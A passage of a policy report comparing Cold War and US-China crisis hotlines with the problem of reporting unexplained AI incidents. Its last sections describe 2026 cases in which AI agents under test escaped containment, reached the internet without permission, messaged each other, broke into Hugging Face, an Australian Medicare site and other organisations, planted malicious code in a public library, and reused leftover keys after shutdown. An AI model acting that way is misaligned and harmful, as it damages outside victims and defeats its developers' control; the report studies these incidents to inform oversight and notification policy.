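These counts total 33,281 messages in six years, of which 26, fewer than one in a thousand, concerned a cyber incident. Not all 26 were between Washington and Moscow, because the row combines US-Russian notices with those sent through the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE), a security body that includes both countries. The counts evidently leave out the routine line tests, which take place every two hours and would add more than 4,000 messages a year.

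Ad hoc messages have no separate row. Any that appear are probably among the 76 service and miscellaneous messages, along with maintenance notes. The centers therefore seem to have sent very few messages beyond those that agreements required.

The large message totals mainly reflect how many notices the treaties required. New START required notices about specific events, such as the movement of a missile, so staff knew when a message was due. But a government that finds intruders in its computers has to decide whether to report them, and a detailed notice may reveal how it detected them. This probably explains part of the difference in message numbers, though nobody has published governments' reasons for choosing not to send messages.

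Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that routine traffic makes the system predictable, so staff can handle a message quickly and trust where it came from. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the habit helps when something unexpected happens. They offer two cases on this question, one in which the Americans used the center and one in which the Norwegians did not.

### The alert of 11 September 2001

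After the September 11 attacks, the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3, the same level that had surprised Brezhnev in October 1973. This time the Americans wanted Moscow to know the reason at once, but the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, sent a message through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center instead. It gave the alert level and continued, "This is not directed at Russia, this is due to current emergency situations."

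The message had several advantages that a message about a less familiar event would lack. The cause of the alert was on television worldwide, so the Russians could check the explanation themselves. The Americans knew what their own forces were doing and why. Relations between the two countries were also fairly good, and President Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President George W. Bush and offer help.

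Gottemoeller and Zhukov mention Putin's call but do not say that Armitage's message prompted it. They also do not give the hour the message arrived or any Russian account of what happened next. Their evidence, which comes from the American center's director and the State Department, shows that the center could send an explanation when another line had failed, and that a deputy secretary could do this without the president writing to his counterpart. This evidence does not show that Russian commanders would otherwise have misread the alert.

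### A Norwegian rocket

In January 1995 Norwegian scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket. They had notified the Russian foreign ministry beforehand through an established procedure, but the notice never reached the defence ministry, and nobody has established why. When Russia's early warning system detected the rocket, its crews did not know what it was.

President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert. For several minutes he and his military leaders considered whether to activate the briefcases that would let them order a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe this as perhaps one of the closest nuclear calls so far. They draw on Peter Pry's book *War Scare* (1999) for their account of the lost notice, and they think it "fair to assume" that the notice would have reached the right people if Norway and Russia had arranged to send it through the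 Russian center.

The Russian center's location supports them, because a message sent there would have arrived inside the defence ministry, past the point where the actual message was lost. The arrangement was also technically plausible, because around that time the center was starting to handle messages from other European governments over an OSCE network.

But no agreement called for such a message. The 1987 agreement was between Washington and Moscow, and the 1988 launch notification agreement applied only to their intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. It did not cover research rockets or bind Norway. The two countries would have had to negotiate something new. If they had seen the danger clearly enough to do that, they might instead have fixed the existing procedure, and sending a copy of the notice to the defence ministry could have worked nearly as well.

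A notice that reached the right ministry might also have failed to reach the people watching the screens. Staff at the center would have needed instructions to pass notices about scientific rockets to the warning crews, and the crews would have needed the notice at hand when the rocket appeared. Nobody knows why the foreign ministry failed to pass on the notice, so it is hard to rule out a similar failure in another office. The center would probably have made the scare less likely, but it might not have prevented it.

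### Warnings about computers

In 2013 the United States and Russia began using the centers to notify each other about cyber incidents. This was a considerable change, because a missile launch has a known origin, while the source of a computer attack may take weeks to trace and may remain in dispute.

American newspapers reported in November 2016 that the Obama administration had used the channel shortly before that year's election to warn Moscow against interfering. The warning was closer to the rebukes leaders had sent over the hotline than to an inquiry about an unexplained event, because Washington had already publicly blamed the Russian government for hacking.

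In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders entered American government and company networks by tampering with updates to widely used software. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the American center reported the attack to OSCE partners, the first use of an arrangement for sharing findings about who was behind a cyber event. Gottemoeller and Zhukov give no example of either side using the centers to ask the other about a cyber incident and getting an answer, the exchange that would be most useful after an unexplained AI incident.

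### Through the war and after New START

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Putin put his strategic forces on what he called a special duty regime. The United States postponed a missile test and left its own nuclear alert level unchanged. Notices under the New START treaty continued, and Russia sent 891 in 2022, up from 677 the year before.

In February 2023 Russia suspended New START and made its return conditional on the United States ending its support for Ukraine's defence. The United States kept sending its own notices until June, hoping Russia would resume. Both governments said they would keep giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, said that staff still tested the channels periodically, and Daniel confirmed that test messages went back and forth several times a day.

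During this period Russian leaders were also making veiled nuclear threats. Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge that the centers couldn't deal with these, because they were built to prevent misunderstandings and the threats were deliberate. The centers could still keep an ordinary missile test from looking like part of a threat.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), President Donald Trump declined Putin's offer for both sides to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year. No treaty has replaced it. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes this largely to the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up.

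New START's expiry ended the requirement to send most of the messages between the two centers. In 2022, New START accounted for 2,073 messages and the two treaties on nuclear explosions for 16. Daniel's counts do not list notices under the launch agreement separately, so the regular traffic that would remain under that agreement cannot be estimated from them.

Launch notices still had their own legal basis when New START ended, because the 1988 agreement has no expiry date and a government that wants to leave must give 12 months' written notice. There was some confusion about whether the notices would survive. The Russian news agency TASS quoted a commentator named Korotchenko, who described them as a practice under New START and said it was essential to keep them after the treaty ended.

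Russia says it still sends launch notices. In August 2026 its foreign ministry told TASS that Moscow shares data on a reciprocal basis under several bilateral notification arrangements, including one with Washington, according to Life.ru's *МИД России назвал несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). The ministry did not mention the centers, but the 1988 agreement requires the two governments to use them for launch notices. It gave no figures, and it had a reason to present Russia as reliable because it was responding to a call by the United States and 40 other countries for at least 24 hours' notice of missile and space launches. The ministry said the call was aimed at somebody else.

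In the *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), published by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, the signatories complained about recent missile tests in the Pacific, where China had fired a missile in July. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's text of the same title, the State Department objected because China gave only a few hours' notice and too little detail. China does not belong to the Hague Code of Conduct, under which 145 countries have agreed to give notice of launches.

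The link between Washington and Moscow thus continued after most of the diplomacy around it had ended. The United States had broken off a separate dialogue with Russia on strategic stability after the invasion of Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). On 19 November 2026, the United States, Russia and China announced a new dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, after their presidents met in Shenzhen, but their joint statement did not set out any steps.

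## Why have similar channels between the United States and China often gone unanswered?

The United States and China have three channels that resemble the Cold War ones: a hotline between their leaders, regular talks on safety at sea and in the air, and a telephone line between their defence ministries. In most crises between the two countries since 1999, Chinese leaders and officers have refused American calls or taken many hours to answer. Most of the refusals were protests, and some of the delays came from waiting for leaders' approval. China has also broken off military talks several times but has always resumed them, and the two militaries met in Shanghai in November 2026.

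### How the three channels work

President Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger suggested a direct line to the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, in 1971 and got no reply, according to Witherspoon, Wichterman and Singh (2024) in *Modernizing Sino-U.S. Confidence-Building Measures*, a study for the Carter Center. In 1989, after the violence in Tiananmen Square, President George H. W. Bush tried and failed to reach Deng Xiaoping. The two governments began negotiating seriously only after a confrontation over Taiwan in 1996. President Bill Clinton and the Chinese leader, Jiang Zemin, agreed on a hotline in 1997, and their foreign ministers announced it in April 1998. Because leaders speak over this line instead of exchanging text, as they did on the Moscow hotline, they have less time to consult anyone before they reply.

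In January 1998 the two defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which provides for yearly talks on safety at sea and in the air. The two countries take turns hosting the talks and keep the details confidential. David Winkler, who advised the American delegation, writes for the U.S. Naval Institute that much of the text came from the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The Americans kept "incidents at sea" out of the title because it sounded like the Cold War. The negotiators also left out the special signals between ships, though China and other Pacific navies later adopted a common set. In November 2014 the two defence ministers signed rules of behaviour for ships, including one against simulated attacks, and in 2015 they added rules for aircraft.

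In a memo for Brookings, Rush Doshi calls these texts less binding and less detailed than the Soviet agreement they copy. They also do not cover China's coast guard or its maritime militia, the civilian vessels that work alongside its navy.

The third channel, the Defense Telephone Link, took years to negotiate. The Pentagon announced the agreement on 29 February 2008 (Patterson, *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*). Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first call that April and congratulated the Chinese defence minister, Liang Guanglie, on his promotion (Baker, 2008, *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China*). An American request goes first to a telecommunications office in Zhongnanhai, the compound where China's leaders work. That office passes it to military headquarters or the defence ministry.

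A call on this line needs 48 hours' notice, except in emergencies. American writers often report the notice rule, and Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, give it as a reason the line would be too slow for AI. But under a later annex, published by the USC US-China Institute, either side can request a call in a crisis without advance notice. The other side should reply in writing within 24 hours, and if the person requested is unavailable, either side can suggest someone else. The annex recommends completing the call within 48 hours of the request.

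These terms are still slow compared with June 1967, when most hotline messages arrived in under ten minutes. They are also voluntary, and the written reply may be a refusal. Neither the 2008 agreement nor the annex defines "crisis," as Witherspoon and colleagues point out, so the two sides can disagree about whether the exception applies.

### Who called, and what happened

In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American forces mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. According to Freeman and McFarland's *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026), Clinton tried to call Jiang, who refused to speak to him for several days and suspended military contacts. Cooper and Stokes count this as a failure of the leaders' hotline, then about a year old. That same week, Jiang spoke to the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, over China's hotline to Moscow about matters unrelated to the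 bombing. When Clinton and Jiang did talk, it helped. Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, concluded that one telephone call between them changed how the two governments handled the affair.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan, and the damaged EP-3 landed there. Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador in Beijing, phoned the Chinese foreign ministry. Freeman and McFarland say the ministry took 12 hours to answer him. Morris and Marcrum (2022), in *Another “Hotline” with China Isn’t the Answer*, say it took 24, and quote an embassy official, John Keefe, who called it "the day of phone calls not returned".

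Accounts of the Hainan collision also disagree about which line the Americans used. Karson and Koh write that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered, but Morris and Marcrum say that nobody used it. Witherspoon and colleagues say the calls were made on the Defense Telephone Link, which did not exist until 2008. The best-described attempt is the ambassador's call to the foreign ministry, which is evidence about how quickly Chinese officials could respond, not about either hotline. Wu also faults President George W. Bush's administration for demanding accountability in public instead of pressing for it privately. Washington itself later suspended contacts, including academic visits and trips by six congressional delegations.

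The telephone link between the two defence ministries made little difference at first. In 2009, five Chinese vessels shadowed the *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship, in the South China Sea. American commanders in the Pacific called the American embassy in Beijing, which called the Chinese foreign ministry, which called the Chinese military. In 2016, a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone. Its crew acknowledged the Americans' radio messages asking for the drone back, then ignored them. Neither government appears to have used the telephone link.

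In the autumn of 2020, by contrast, a call got through. American officials had learned that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), feared an "October surprise", an attack that President Donald Trump might order before the election. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link to reassure him, reportedly saying, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time" (Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). Freeman and McFarland count this call as a success. Milley made another call around the time of the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, after intelligence suggested that China again feared an American strike.

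Published accounts do not describe a Chinese officer using the line, even in 2020, to ask what the Americans were planning. Freeman and McFarland give some of the credit to unofficial contacts between the two countries, through which the Pentagon learned of China's fears before Milley made the call. The line worked for reassurance, but only after Washington had found out by other means that Beijing was afraid.

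In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin both tried and failed to reach their Chinese counterparts. China cancelled several military dialogues in retaliation for the visit, including the maritime talks. It did not formally suspend the telephone link, but Karson and Koh believe it was unusable in practice.

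In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Austin called China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, on the link shortly afterwards, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*. American officials had understood the link to be for this kind of event, but Wei refused the call. His ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

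China has made the same complaint about the United States, saying that Washington ignored its attempts to make contact after American Starlink satellites passed close to China's space station. American officials denied that China had tried any official channel.

### Why the calls failed

Morris and Marcrum write that Chinese officers may not speak to a foreign military in a crisis until Communist Party leaders approve what they will say. Freeman and McFarland add that a junior official who spoke to Americans directly could face accusations of foreign influence. Wu describes the same difficulty from the Chinese side. In 1999 and 2001, the foreign ministry had permission to talk but did not always know what the military had done. It also could not make any decision without the Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the party.

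This explanation fits the Hainan collision well, since the officials Prueher was calling may have had nothing they were allowed to say. It is less convincing for the Belgrade bombing, when Clinton was calling Jiang, the top leader, although Jiang may have wanted his colleagues' agreement first. It does not explain the balloon incident. Since Wei's ministry gave a reason for refusing the call, somebody must already have made a decision.

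Political protest better explains the balloon incident, Jiang's willingness to talk to Yeltsin but not to Clinton, and the cancelled talks of 2022. China has treated other governments similarly. In 2014 it ignored Vietnamese calls about Chinese vessels in disputed waters. In 2017 South Korea waited more than 15 minutes for an answer about Chinese bombers, while Beijing was angry about an American missile defence system in South Korea.

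Morris and Marcrum go further and argue that the PLA stays silent to gain an advantage. They quote its 2020 textbook, *Science of Military Strategy*, which tells officers to plan the "way, channel, timing, and degree" of what they reveal. That advice alone is weak evidence, because most governments choose what to say and when. American officials spent three weeks choosing a reply to Brezhnev in 1979. Another passage supports the argument better. It recommends coercion during a crisis and, if that fails, a small battle to prevent a larger one. But a textbook only shows how officers are taught to think, and none of the five main cases includes Chinese records that show why a leader refused a call.

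The United States has also cut off military contacts in protest. *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan, 2009) reports that it suspended them after the Tiananmen crackdown in 1989 and began to restore them in 1993. But American officials, unlike their Chinese counterparts, have usually wanted phone lines to stay open during disputes.

#### "You are safest when you stay away"

Chinese officials most often object to these channels because of American ships and aircraft near China's coast. If the two militaries agree on how to meet safely, surveillance becomes less risky for the Americans, who may then do more of it. American writers call this problem "seatbelts for speeders". Tan Kefei, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, said Washington should not claim to want a hotline while it "keeps boosting its military presence" in the region, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021).

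Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the resulting deadlock. He writes that for more than two decades, Americans wanted to discuss how ships and aircraft could avoid dangerous encounters, and the Chinese answered that the encounters should stop. When the Americans asked Chinese ships to keep a safe distance, the Chinese replied, "You are safest when you stay away" (Zhou, 2021, *US and China should learn from the Cold War*).

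The Chinese argument has some force, because the Incidents at Sea Agreement let both navies continue spying, and China objects to the spying itself. The Soviet Union could spy off American coasts in return. China was much less able to do so in 1998, so safety rules helped the Americans more. However, the argument assumes that the Americans would fly and sail near China less often if doing so were more dangerous, and nobody has tested this. Comparing the number of American surveillance flights before and after the rules of 2014 and 2015 would help test it.

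The argument explains China's resistance to detailed rules better than it explains the unanswered calls. It might account for some of the silence during the Hainan incident, which involved a surveillance aircraft. It doesn't apply to the Belgrade bombing, and the positions were reversed in the balloon incident, when the Chinese craft was the intruder and the United States complained.

Zhou himself praises the confidence-building measures of the Cold War and credits professional conduct with helping to keep it from turning into a real war. In a later article, the South China Morning Post's *War in the Taiwan Strait?*, he compares encounters in the South China Sea to the clashes that led to the 1972 agreement. He has called for a similar agreement between China and the United States, along with changes to answer the Chinese objection. The PLA could carry out surveillance in American waters,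 as the Americans do near China, and China would change its law to allow foreign ships innocent passage through its territorial sea. These changes would come close to the equal exposure that helped the Soviet agreement last.

Drew Thompson, who managed military relations with China at the Pentagon from 2011 to 2018, doubted that the plan would work. He told the South China Morning Post, in *Would a Cold War-style agreement help prevent China-US tensions from escalating?*, that no memorandum would prevent an incident if Chinese pilots flew unprofessionally. He preferred to restart the existing maritime talks, which China had suspended. Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University who spoke at the Wilson Center, thought the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union had changed the form of their confrontation without easing tension.

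#### No Cuban missile crisis

Many American and Chinese writers point out that the United States and China have never been through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis together. Thompson uses this point to dispute Zhou's comparison, and Witherspoon and colleagues cite it as one reason China has been less willing than the Soviet Union to use a hotline.

Chinese scholars add that the balance of power differs from that of the Cold War. Zhou argues that American and Soviet forces deterred each other through mutually assured destruction and kept to separate spheres of influence, while American warships regularly sail close to islands that China holds. Freeman and McFarland report the view of Hu Bo of Peking University that the weaker side cannot be as open as the stronger one. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua says that China puts its ability to retaliate, and the secrecy that protects that ability, ahead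 of reassuring the Americans.

But the United States and China had no shared near-disaster behind them in any of these cases, so its absence cannot explain why Milley got through and Austin did not. China's history also fits this explanation poorly, since it suggests that a frightening crisis does not always convince governments they need a hotline. In 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border, and some scholars think the conflict could have turned nuclear. Soviet leaders tried to telephone Mao Zedong, but the Chinese operator called them revisionists and refused to connect them. China and Russia did not set up their present hotline until 1998.

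Fear during the crisis may matter more. Zhao, a specialist interviewed by the Institute for Security and Technology (2024), says that China typically prefers private, direct contact when it is genuinely worried about escalation. Freeman and McFarland likewise argue that China welcomed Milley's call because it thought an attack might be close. Beijing took the call even though the two governments had exchanged harsh words over COVID-19 earlier that year and Washington had closed the Chinese consulate in Houston. This suggests that fear of an attack can outweigh China's wish to protest. But this is a single case, and Milley was not calling about those disputes, whereas Clinton in 1999 and Austin in 2023 were calling about the acts that had angered Beijing.

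| Event | Waiting for approval | Protest | Objection to US surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1999 | Weak; the top leader refused | Strong; he spoke to Yeltsin that week | Irrelevant |
| Hainan, 2001 | Strong; the ministry answered after a delay | Possible | Possible |
| Milley's call, 2020 | Fits; leaders had time to approve it | Weak; China had grievances but took the call | Does not explain why the call succeeded |
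| Taiwan visit, 2022 | Possible at first | Strong; China cancelled talks as well | Weak |
| Balloon, 2023 | Weak; the ministry gave its reason | Strong | Irrelevant; the intruder was Chinese |

### Talks that stop and start again

The maritime talks are the best evidence that China sees some use in such channels. In 2008 China cut off military contacts over a $6.5 billion American arms sale to Taiwan and demanded that Washington cancel the sale before contacts resumed. But in February 2009 it invited Pentagon officials to Beijing even though the sale was going ahead, according to The Washington Times (2009). A dispute over the agenda later interrupted the yearly maritime meetings, and the Taiwan visit stopped them again in 2022.

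Doshi was cautiously hopeful in 2020, partly because Beijing had indicated that it would no longer let political quarrels interrupt the whole military relationship. He also argued that the PLA was becoming less afraid of revealing weakness, and that the two countries' interests in safety would become more similar as the PLA operated further from home. Those changes may yet matter, but they did not stop a political quarrel from interrupting talks in August 2022.

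In November 2023 Chinese leader Xi Jinping promised President Joe Biden that he would reopen the military channels. In September 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, spoke by video to the head of the PLA's Southern Theater Command, whose area includes the South China Sea. Defence officials also met in Beijing that month. The maritime talks took place in Shanghai in April 2025. That November Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, agreed to set up channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems, according to *U.S., China seek direct military communications to 'deconflict and de-escalate'* (2025), an article in The Watch, a magazine for military readers. The article also relays the judgement that none of the recent talks had produced a reliable crisis link.

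The two militaries met again in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, for their second working group meeting of the year and the annual session. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) reports that they reviewed how both sides had followed the rules of behaviour over the past year. The Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) quotes a Chinese military expert as saying that regular talks could reduce miscalculation. Both outlets belong to the Chinese state or the party, and neither article mentions a particular incident or a change in conduct, so it is hard to tell whether the talks had the kind of effect that John Lehman described in the 1980s.

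China seems to value these talks most as a way to repair relations after a crisis, which is how Freeman and McFarland read the record. Some Chinese accounts of trust support this reading. A language scholar told Witherspoon and colleagues that Chinese thinking treats confidence-building measures as a result of trust rather than its starting point. Yu (2022) describes a top-down approach in which leaders first agree on principles and then create the conditions for practical cooperation. The Chinese military's report on the November meeting, *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (China Military Online, 2026), says the meeting was meant to implement a consensus between the two heads of state.

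If the talks depend on that consensus, they are likely to stop when it breaks down. The Soviet navy kept meeting the Americans after the invasion of Afghanistan, when the two governments agreed on very little. Winkler thinks the level of the agreement matters, because the 1972 accord was between governments, while the Chinese one binds only two ministries, and Chinese party leaders can order their ministry to stop meeting. He recommends a new agreement between the governments. That might make the meetings harder to cancel, but Jiang refused Clinton's call even though their hotline was already at the highest level.

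## How does an unexplained AI incident differ from a nuclear or naval accident?

A government can explain an accident through a channel only if it knows the accident has happened. When a missile tube exploded on the Soviet submarine K-219 in 1986, the crew knew at once, and the navy could tell Moscow. In 2026, AI companies learned that their systems had broken into other people's computers only weeks or months afterward. In one case, the victim announced the break-in before the company knew about it.

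### The incidents of 2026

The incidents involved AI agents, programs in which a model works through a task by itself, searching the internet and running software. In July, agents escaped from a closed environment where OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing their hacking skills. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, nobody intended this, and the agents were only trying to solve their test problems.

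Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, and the first break-in was in April.

In June, an OpenAI agent with the harmless task of researching medical spending hacked a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no sign that it read patient records. The best account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament. Most of the dates for the other two cases come from the companies themselves.

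| Incident | Event | Developer noticed | Victim learned | A government learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July; link to the break-in on 20 July | Of the break-in, by 16 July; of OpenAI's part, 20 July | Of the break-in, by 16 July, from the victim |
| Three Anthropic cases | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July, for the two Anthropic could reach | Anthropic's account mentions no notice |
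| Medicare website | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September, from an email sent the day before | Signals agency, 15 September; prime minister's office, nine days after the email |

(Some accounts date the Medicare breach to 18 June because of the time difference.)

The Anthropic and Medicare cases came to light because the companies searched their old records after the Hugging Face break-in. Such searches can miss cases. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that on 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, that its first search had overlooked. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more. Days earlier, independent researchers had reported about 18,000 posts by AI agents on an obscure German wiki, and OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

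### The company holds the facts

In a nuclear or naval accident, the armed forces own the ship or the weapon, so the state can find out what happened by asking its own officers. In the Hugging Face case, the evidence was split between two companies. Hugging Face could see what the intruder had done, and OpenAI had records of what its agents had done, but for several days neither company connected the two.

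On 16 July Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer, asking whether the intruder had reached its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd behaviour in its own network. The next day its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials after the attack, and its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The companies had been in contact since 17 July, but they worked out what had happened only when they compared technical details.

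The American government was no better informed. Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the attack by 16 July, and Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, citing Reuters, suggests that the FBI had heard about it before OpenAI, the likely culprit, contacted Hugging Face. But OpenAI did not yet know that its agent was responsible, so it could not have told the FBI. If the victim had been a Chinese company and a Chinese diplomat had called the State Department on 17 July to ask whether Americans were behind the attack, an American official could have denied it in good faith and been wrong.

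Senior officials heard about the case soon after OpenAI went public on 21 July. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* reports that a White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had received a briefing. Congress was further behind, and on 31 July, ten days after the announcement, the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI to ask for a briefing.

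The facts can be scattered even more widely. Anthropic ran the tests in its three cases with an outside company, Irregular. Each company misunderstood the arrangement, and neither knew the test machines could reach the internet. An official in Washington would have needed records from Anthropic, Irregular and the victims to answer a foreign government's question about those cases.

### The harm can appear abroad first

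When fallout from Chernobyl crossed borders, neighbouring countries could measure it for themselves. By contrast, the Australian agency that runs Medicare did not notice the OpenAI agent, and neither did the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach.

On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face break-in and the risks of AI agents. An OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website five weeks earlier, but the directorate did not hear about it until seven and a half weeks after the notice.

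OpenAI then sent its warning to the wrong place. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, the company emailed an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff checked the inbox once a day and began work on the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They spent the following Monday and Tuesday confirming that the flaw was real. Nobody from the agency contacted OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a news site's summary of Australian and American reporting. Norway's 1995 notice of a rocket launch had also reached a government but not the people who needed it.

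OpenAI could at least write directly to an agency of a friendly country. An American company might hesitate to email a Chinese ministry about a security flaw in the ministry's computers, and would probably consult lawyers and officials in Washington first. That would take time, and it would probably be how the American government learned of the flaw.

A single incident can also reach several countries at once. In one of Anthropic's tests, a Claude model put malicious software in a public code library that programmers use worldwide. It stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The AI developer may not know for some time who the victims are, and until it does, it cannot tell its government which foreign governments to call.

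### An agent can look like a spy

K-219 was plainly a Soviet submarine, and the accident had killed Soviet sailors, so it was easy to believe that nobody had blown up the missile on purpose. When an AI agent breaks into a computer, it harms somebody else, and it may have done exactly what a hostile intelligence service would do.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that autonomous agents had carried out the whole attack, but the company did not know which model they ran on. It could have been a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or a model that anyone can download. OpenAI later compared the agents' behaviour to coordinated attacks by "traditional threat actors", meaning human hackers. The agents had also used other people's online accounts, so some of the activity did not appear to come from OpenAI.

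Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Wall Street Journal that the intruder was looking through cybersecurity data, not looking for things to sell, according to Tom's Hardware. This suggested that the intruder was not an ordinary criminal. In hindsight the behavior makes sense, because the agents were looking for help with a cybersecurity test. But a spy would also have little interest in things to sell, so during a confrontation between two governments, the same clue could have made a foreign state look more likely.

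Hugging Face did not blame a foreign state in its disclosure, but this is only mildly reassuring about the risk of misattribution. Australia's Medicare agency and the two organisations that Anthropic reached could not have suspected the wrong culprit, because they learned of an intrusion only when the developer wrote to them. Hugging Face is a company with no forces to put on alert, and it waited only four days for the answer. None of the cases involved a rival government's military or power grid, where officials would be much quicker to suspect a foreign enemy.

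### No obvious moment to send a message

A collision between ships is an obvious trigger for a message, but it is much harder to say when OpenAI should have told somebody about its agents.

- On 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity. Staff traced it to a hacking test, and the people on call advised that the test need not stop.
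- On 5 July, after a shared software store had crashed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline, and testing resumed two days later.
- On 19 July, another alert began the investigation that led to Hugging Face.

Each of the first three looked like a technical problem inside one company, and OpenAI treated it as one. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand at the time how significant the agents' messages were, and that some early signals could have led to a faster response. A trigger broad enough to catch the 27 June alert would probably also catch many alerts that never lead to anything, while one that required proven harm to an outsider would have produced a message on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

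Software companies have long reported flaws in each other's products, and OpenAI followed this custom. On 6 July it told the maker of the crashed software about a weakness that the agents had found. In September it similarly emailed the Australian agency about a "security vulnerability". Both recipients learned about a flaw they could repair. No equivalent custom existed for reporting that an AI system had done something its developer did not want. After the German wiki story, OpenAI wrote that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour, and promised a framework.

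Jacob Krell, a security specialist whom Muncaster quotes, thought a disclosure framework would not be enough: "You can't disclose what you can't see." The wiki posts support this, since thousands accumulated in public before anyone outside the company worked out what they were.

### What a notice gives away

Gorbachev could tell Reagan about the fire on K-219 without helping anyone cause another. A useful notice about an AI break-in has to describe how the agent got in, and other attackers can use the same method until someone fixes the flaw. If the flaw is in widely used software, organisations that had nothing to do with the incident are also at risk. Anthropic published a lightly edited transcript from one of its three cases and withheld the others to protect the victims.

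The problem is worse between rivals because the government that receives the notice has its own hackers. An American warning about a flaw in software that both countries use would help Chinese officials defend their networks, but it would also give Chinese intelligence a way into American networks. The usual answer is to repair the software before sending the details, but the other government may discover the intrusion in the meantime and conclude that the sender was hiding it.

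A notice can also reveal what a company's unreleased models can do. When OpenAI explained the Hugging Face break-in, it disclosed that a prototype it never meant to release had carried out most of the attack, and that agents could find unknown flaws and cooperate to exploit them. A government that sees such abilities as a military advantage may not want a company, or its own diplomats, to describe them to a rival.

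### Copies of the model

The 1971 agreement requires a country to disarm or destroy its weapon after an accident. That is reasonable for a warhead, which is a single object, but a model is a computer file, and a company may be running many copies of it at once.

OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 20 July. By the 23rd, staff believed they had stopped all work on the family of models responsible, but they found another version and shut it down on the 29th. If a foreign government had asked on the 23rd whether the danger was over, OpenAI's best answer would have been wrong. Agents using a model other than the prototype also caused trouble on 19 July, when they found keys that earlier agents had left behind and regained control of the same internal system.

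OpenAI could stop its prototype because it held every copy. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with enough computing power can run the model, and the developer has no record of what it does. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, to investigate a break-in on its own systems because the safeguards on commercial models kept blocking requests to process evidence of an attack. If the intruder had also run on GLM-5.2, the model's Chinese developer could truthfully have said that it made the model but didn't know who was using it. A rule that required the developer's home country to notify others would then apply to a government that had nothing to report.

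### Duties to report at home

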